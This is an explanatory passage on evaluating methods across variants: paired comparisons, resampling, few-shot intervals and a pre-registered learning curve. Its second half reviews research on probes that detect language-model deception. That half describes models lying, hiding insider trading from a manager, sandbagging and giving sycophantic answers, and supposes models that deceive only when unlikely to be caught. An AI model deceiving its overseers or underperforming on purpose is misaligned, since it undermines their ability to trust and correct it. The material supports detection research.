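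Qiu tested a similar formula, with corrections for drawing from a limited pool. Given results from 15 other questions, the formula predicted that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Both factors are medians over 20 repetitions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

### What the interval covers

The first term of the formula is needed only if the tested variants represent a larger group. A hospital that will use a model on only five cell lines, and has tested all five, can leave it out. With five draws per line, the standard error then falls from 0.048 to 0.019. A mean gain of 0.06 would be convincing evidence of an improvement on those five lines, but weak evidence about cell lines in general.

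*Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, uses 100 trials on each task to calculate an uncertainty interval for the average success rate, and states that the result is conditional on the chosen tasks and the trained robots. This narrower approach is legitimate, but readers can't use the interval to judge how the robots would do on another task.

Neither interval describes the gain on a single new variant. Suppose the mean gain is exactly 0.06 and the true gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. Adaptation would still make the model worse on about 27% of new cell lines. A laboratory that plans to study only one new line should therefore look at the individual gains as well as their average.

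### Comparing methods on the same variants

When two methods run on the same variants, evaluators should subtract one score from the other within each variant and then average the differences. This is a paired comparison. Its advantage comes from the last term in:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

Some variants are hard for every method, so the scores of A and B usually have a positive covariance. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.10 between variants and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.063, compared with 0.141 if they were tested on separate sets of variants. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" and recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors.

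Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two language models with about 50% accuracy on a test of 164 programming problems must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, and by 8 points for a paired one. If evaluators also average over repeated answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Averaging reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the models' output, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

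### Resampling by variant

Another way to get an interval is to resample the variants:

1. Average each variant's results over its draws and items, and take the difference between the two methods.
2. Draw V variants at random from the V tested, allowing repeats.
3. Average the differences for the variants drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

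All of a variant's draws and items stay together in each resample, because sampling items individually would wrongly treat those from the same variant as independent evidence.

Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction*, resampled 186 proteins from ProteinGym 20,000 times, keeping all the experiments on a protein together and using the same proteins for both versions of each model. They note that the intervals account for the choice of proteins but not the choice of models. *VLA-Retain* (2026) similarly resampled 40 families of robot tasks, and states that its intervals leave out variation between training seeds and between repeated trials.

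Resampling works poorly with few variants because it can only recombine those that the team tested. In Qiu's experiments, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, the figure was 53% with two software projects and 0% with one. Widening ordinary intervals using a value of ρ from earlier results worked much better, and these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the designs with few templates or projects. A laboratory with only three cell lines could similarly estimate the spread between lines from published experiments, if those used similar lines and methods.

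### Confidence intervals in few-shot studies

Few-shot image studies often report very narrow confidence intervals. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, trace this to how researchers create test tasks. A typical task has 100 images, with five support images and 15 query images for each of five classes. Researchers draw hundreds of these tasks from one dataset and calculate the interval as if the tasks were independent.

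One texture dataset has only 840 test images, enough for at most eight tasks without repeating an image. Drawing 600 tasks uses each image about 71 times on average. For one method, the usual calculation gave an accuracy of 79.6% ± 0.5, while using each image only once gave 84.0% ± 4.5. The first interval describes how much the average would change if someone drew new tasks from the same images. The second also allows for new images. On a dataset with 7.7 million images, where 600 tasks repeat few images, the usual interval was wider because using each image once allowed many more than 600 tasks.

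When each image was used only once, 57 of 135 comparisons between methods were conclusive without pairing and 94 were conclusive with it. In one comparison, on traffic signs, the usual calculation favoured one method and the paired test favoured the other. Lafargue and colleagues attribute this to one method doing better on the particular dataset but worse on the wider distribution it was drawn from. However, average accuracies on the traffic signs also fell by 6 to 9 points when each image appeared only once, so the two procedures probably tested the classes in different proportions.

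In simulations, Bragg and colleagues found that 95% intervals needed more than 60 episodes to have close to the correct coverage, whereas earlier benchmarks had used as few as one, five or ten. They chose 90 to balance precision against the computation required. All these calculations concern new episodes from the same dataset, so they cannot replace testing on more datasets.

### How the class partition affects the ranking

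Zero-shot image studies usually compare methods on one standard partition of the classes into training and test sets. In *Performance Variability in Zero-Shot Classification*, Molina and Sánchez (2021) instead ran two methods, ESZSL and SJE, on 22 random partitions of each dataset. The table gives the average per-class accuracy, in percent, with the standard deviation across partitions.

| Dataset | ESZSL | SJE | p-value |
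|---|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 55.9 ± 1.9 | 59.7 ± 2.2 | < 0.001 |
| CUB (birds) | 53.8 ± 2.2 | 56.2 ± 2.4 | < 0.001 |
| AWA1 (animals) | 69.3 ± 9.0 | 69.5 ± 8.3 | 0.87 |
| AWA2 (animals) | 71.5 ± 9.5 | 69.3 ± 9.6 | 0.18 |

SJE was better on scenes and birds, but neither method was consistently ahead on animals. On AWA1, which method has the higher average depends on the measure. ESZSL leads 69.7 to 68.9 if every image counts equally. Molina and Sánchez don't report how often the ranking changed from one partition to another. But with a standard deviation of about 9 points, a score from a single partition of the animals is weak evidence of how a method would do on other animals.

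The spread may be larger on animals because the standard partitions have far fewer test classes for animals than for birds or scenes, so an unusually easy or hard class has more influence. Random partitions can also return classes from the image network's pretraining to the test set, and the number of such classes would vary. The p-values need some caution because the 22 partitions reuse the same classes and so aren't independent. *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* (2016) had already found large variation on animals over 300 random partitions.

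Kirchheim and colleagues estimated how often the winning method would change. They ran five methods 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with new class partitions and seeds. To imitate a typical study, they drew five results for each method and declared the method with the highest average the winner. They repeated this 10,000 times, and three of the methods each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. They seem to have drawn each method's results separately, so comparing all the methods on the same partitions would probably make the winner more stable.

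### A pre-registered learning curve

In November 2026, Lucca's *Train After You Measure* tested whether a fine-tuned language model could sort one person's emails better than a much simpler classifier trained on the same labels. Lucca registered the test set, the predictions and the rules for judging them before fine-tuning any of the main study's models. Training budgets ranged from 50 to 587 labelled emails, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones, and the test set was always the same 135 emails. The main prediction was that a 4-billion-parameter model would beat the simple classifier by at least 3 percentage points at every budget of 300 labels or more.

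| Labelled emails | 0 | 100 | 400 | 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | – | 70.4% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 53.3% | 69.6% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Difference in points | – | −0.7 | +2.6 | +3.3 |

The prediction failed because the model missed the margin at 400 labels. One email changes accuracy by 0.74 points, so the model fell short by about half an email, averaged over two seeds. At 587 labels both classifiers were less accurate, and the model passed the margin only because the simple classifier's accuracy fell more. Without the registration, it would have been easy to report only the largest budget and call the result a success.

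The test set was too small to settle the question. The 95% interval for the simple classifier's accuracy with 587 labels runs from 65.3% to 80.1%, about 15 points wide. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons is that the difference between two models varies about as much as one model's score, so the interval for the difference would be similarly wide. By the same rule, an observed 3-point lead would be only just significant with about 800 test emails, and a study would need about 1,600 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

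Other evidence also suggests that small tests can't separate similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that it often took as many as 250 questions to consistently rank language models with similar scores. With 25 questions, more than half of the comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable.

The same 135 emails were enough to show that labels helped, since fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by about 23 points over its zero-shot score. They were also enough to rule out a large advantage for either system in sorting emails by type. But they all came from one inbox, so the study has a single variant and can't show how much the results differ between people. Lucca had earlier registered two predictions about a second user but had no data to test them.

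## Deception detectors tested on new kinds of deception

Language models sometimes make statements that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. For example, a model acting as a trader may hide from its manager that it used inside information. Developers want detectors that also catch kinds of deception the developers have never observed. To test whether a detector can do this, researchers can train it on some kinds of deception and test it on others, treating each kind as a variant and each reply as an example.

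### Linear probes and their labels

Many of these detectors are linear probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to those numbers. Researchers collect honest and deceptive replies, average the activations over each reply to get a list h, and fit weights w and a constant b:

probability of deception = σ(w · h + b)

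The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and replies whose activations are further along it get a higher score. Probes take little compute to run and may detect a lie that looks convincing in writing. But a probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. If every deceptive reply in that data followed an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the effect of the instruction and miss lies that a model tells unprompted.

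The kind of deception that matters most for safety may have very few labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They give several reasons why such examples are hard to label:

- A model that plays a lying secret agent may be writing fiction, with no intention of fooling anyone.
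- A prompt can change what the model treats as true. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim, so the claim may not have been a lie.
- A false statement may be a trained reflex. To rule this out, researchers need to check whether the model's behaviour changes with what its listener believes.

Smith and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception. The experiments below use substitutes, such as role play and lies the model is prompted to tell. Clear cases of strategic deception could also remain rare, because a model might deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*).

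### Is the information missing or misweighted?

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on 231 role-play replies from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and must either report on the trade or answer a direct question about it. In the third, which covers sandbagging, the model follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks.

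A low score could mean that the activations don't contain the information needed to recognise the new deception, or that the probe gives this information the wrong weights. To find out which, the researchers identified the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They then trained new probes on labels from each target dataset, using only each reply's position along those 100 directions. The table gives AUROCs, where guessing scores 0.5.

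| How the probe was made | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, direct question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on target labels, 100 source directions | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |
| Trained on role play, directions chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Trained on role play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |

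The target-trained probes did much better than the role-play probe, even though they had only part of the information available to it. The role-play probe therefore had the useful information but weighted it wrongly.

The probes in the second row were trained with five-fold cross-validation, each on four fifths of the clear target replies (about 204, 98 and 497 labels), so their scores aren't zero-shot results. These probes may also rely on cues specific to one scenario, so their scores don't prove that the three kinds of deception share a signal.

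The third row is better evidence of a shared signal because its weights come only from role-play data. Yoo and Skapars added one direction at a time, always the one that most improved the target score, and stopped after about 8 to 15. Nearly the right weights can therefore be learned from role-play data once the misleading directions are excluded. But Yoo and Skapars needed target labels to choose the directions, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

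The method in the last row needed no target labels. GPT-5-mini compared the role-play replies at the two ends of each direction and rated how useful the contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The 19 highest-rated directions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. The study covers one small language model and one source dataset, so other sources may give different results.

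### Choosing the best probe afterwards

Another approach is to train many probes and look for one that works everywhere. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, which the researchers inserted as the model's reply after a prompt asking for either honesty or deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the statements, the layer and the part of the reply used. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and no other factor explained more than 3%.

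They therefore wrote new pairs of prompts, including 16 for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and forgery. They compared the resulting probes with a standard probe on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain | Target labels used to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.689 | – | None |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 | 150, from three of the datasets |
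| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 | Every label in the test |

For the last row, the researchers ran all the type-specific probes on each dataset and reported the highest score, a choice that requires the test labels. Some of the gain may be luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would reach about 0.64 on average. Natarajan and colleagues' probes are often similar to one another, which reduces this effect, but the 0.108 gain is still best read as an upper limit on what choosing among these probes could achieve.

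It isn't a ceiling on detection in general, because probes trained on labelled replies from the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This again suggests that the information is usually present. The average gain also depends heavily on one dataset, where the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Without that dataset, the gain would average about 0.084.

Two further tests suggest that the gain isn't all luck. In one, the researchers chose a probe using half of a dataset, and it ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Choosing a probe this way still requires labels from the target dataset.

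The other test fixed the choice of probe in advance. The researchers generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types and tested the probe designed for that type. The matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. If the cases were independent, a probe no better than the standard one would win at least 12 about 4% of the time. Matching a probe to a known type can therefore help, but the synthetic scenarios called for the same behaviours that the probes' training prompts described, so the test doesn't show that a developer could obtain the full 0.108 on more realistic deception.

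### Why some studies find good transfer

Other studies range from near-perfect transfer to scores well below chance, partly because they differ in what they count as new.

*Rift* (2026) tested its probe only on new topics. The probe, trained on lies about one kind of fact, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about other kinds. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

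*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) varied the reason for lying. Llama-3.1-70B was either told to deceive (instructed) or only given an incentive to do so (spontaneous). Probes trained on the spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones. Training on instructed lies and testing on spontaneous ones gave 0.918, and this direction matters more in practice because instructed lies are easier to collect. That score is still high, but it is partly a result of selection, since it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best on the spontaneous lies.

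Luikham's probes did much worse when they had to identify the type of lie. After training on instructed lies, they correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous setting, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Deception detectors tend to score lower on more varied lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on instructed lies from four language models. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Adding training data raised the score on instructed lies, but beyond about 560 replies it lowered the average score on other kinds.

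How well a detector works may also depend on what caused the model to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that when a prompt asked for the lie, four detectors worked better on more capable models. The same detectors transferred poorly to 13 models fine-tuned to lie.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both good and bad transfer in the same model. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as definitions or logical claims, worked well on the other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them, so some directions do work across kinds. But that probe had labelled examples of every kind it was tested on, so its score doesn't measure transfer to a new one.

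Ying and colleagues could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by measuring how closely its direction matched that of a probe trained on the target data. This comparison helps explain failures afterwards, but a developer can't use it to anticipate failures on a new kind of deception, because training the second probe requires labelled target data.

A fairer test of mixed training excludes the target dataset from the training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the target raised the average on the target to 0.850, though the larger amount of training data may account for some of the improvement.

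Mixing training data doesn't always help. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to a probe's training data, separately and together. The full mixture was not the best option on any of the four target datasets. All three kinds came from one collection, so the mixture may have added less variety than Al Zami and colleagues' datasets did.

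### Good ranking with no lies caught

A deployed detector needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. In one Liars' Bench dataset of replies to hazardous questions, almost all the lies are false claims not to know the answer. A probe in Al Zami and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it caught none of the 139 lies. This can happen if every reply in the new dataset, honest or not, scores lower than ordinary replies.

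The researchers also set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest replies. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four language models. Even these results aren't strictly zero-shot, because setting the threshold required replies from the target dataset that were known to be honest.

A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be too high. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A detector that catches 47% of them finds 47 lies but also flags 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 22 is correct. Running several specialised probes adds more false alarms. If 16 probes each independently flag a random 1% of honest replies, together they flag about 15%.

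Results on the same dataset show why detectors should be compared with a simple baseline. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." The probe's score fell from 0.936 to 0.779. Random directions sometimes reached 0.733, so much of the original score could have come from wording.

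### A design for testing deception detectors

Suppose a team has labelled replies for six kinds of deception and wants to know how its detector would handle another.

1. **Hold out whole types.** Train on four types, use the fifth to choose the layer, prompts and stopping point, and test on the sixth. Rotate until every type has been the target. The held-out type should also have its own prompt template, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising a familiar format. Six types are still too few for a precise estimate of performance on a seventh.

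2. **State the budgets.** Report the number of source labels, and count deceptive and honest target labels separately, including any used to choose a probe or threshold. The separate counts matter because honest replies are much easier to collect. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty test, using 340 honest replies with between one and ten deceptive ones raised the AUROC by an average of 0.055 over using equal numbers. The test replies came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well such a probe would transfer. Budgets also don't carry over from one task to another. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples cost probes for harmful replies a few hundredths of AUROC, but cost probes for instruction-following up to 0.21.

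3. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Set the threshold on honest replies from the source types, aiming for 1%, and leave it unchanged for the target. Then report both the share of lies caught and the actual false-alarm rate on the target. This takes a large set of honest replies. With 100, a single false alarm is already 1%, while with 1,000 a true rate of 1% will usually produce between 4 and 16 false alarms.

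4. **Report each type separately.** Beside each zero-shot score, give the score of a probe trained on that type and of a baseline that uses only the wording. At the deeper of two layers, Moustafa and colleagues' standard probe scored 0.84 on lies about the model itself, 0.56 on a secret about the user, 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions and 0.13 on false denials of knowledge. The average, 0.46, makes the probe look like guesswork. In fact it ranked one kind of lie well and put two others mostly below honest replies, and a developer would need labelled examples of those two to know that the score should be reversed.
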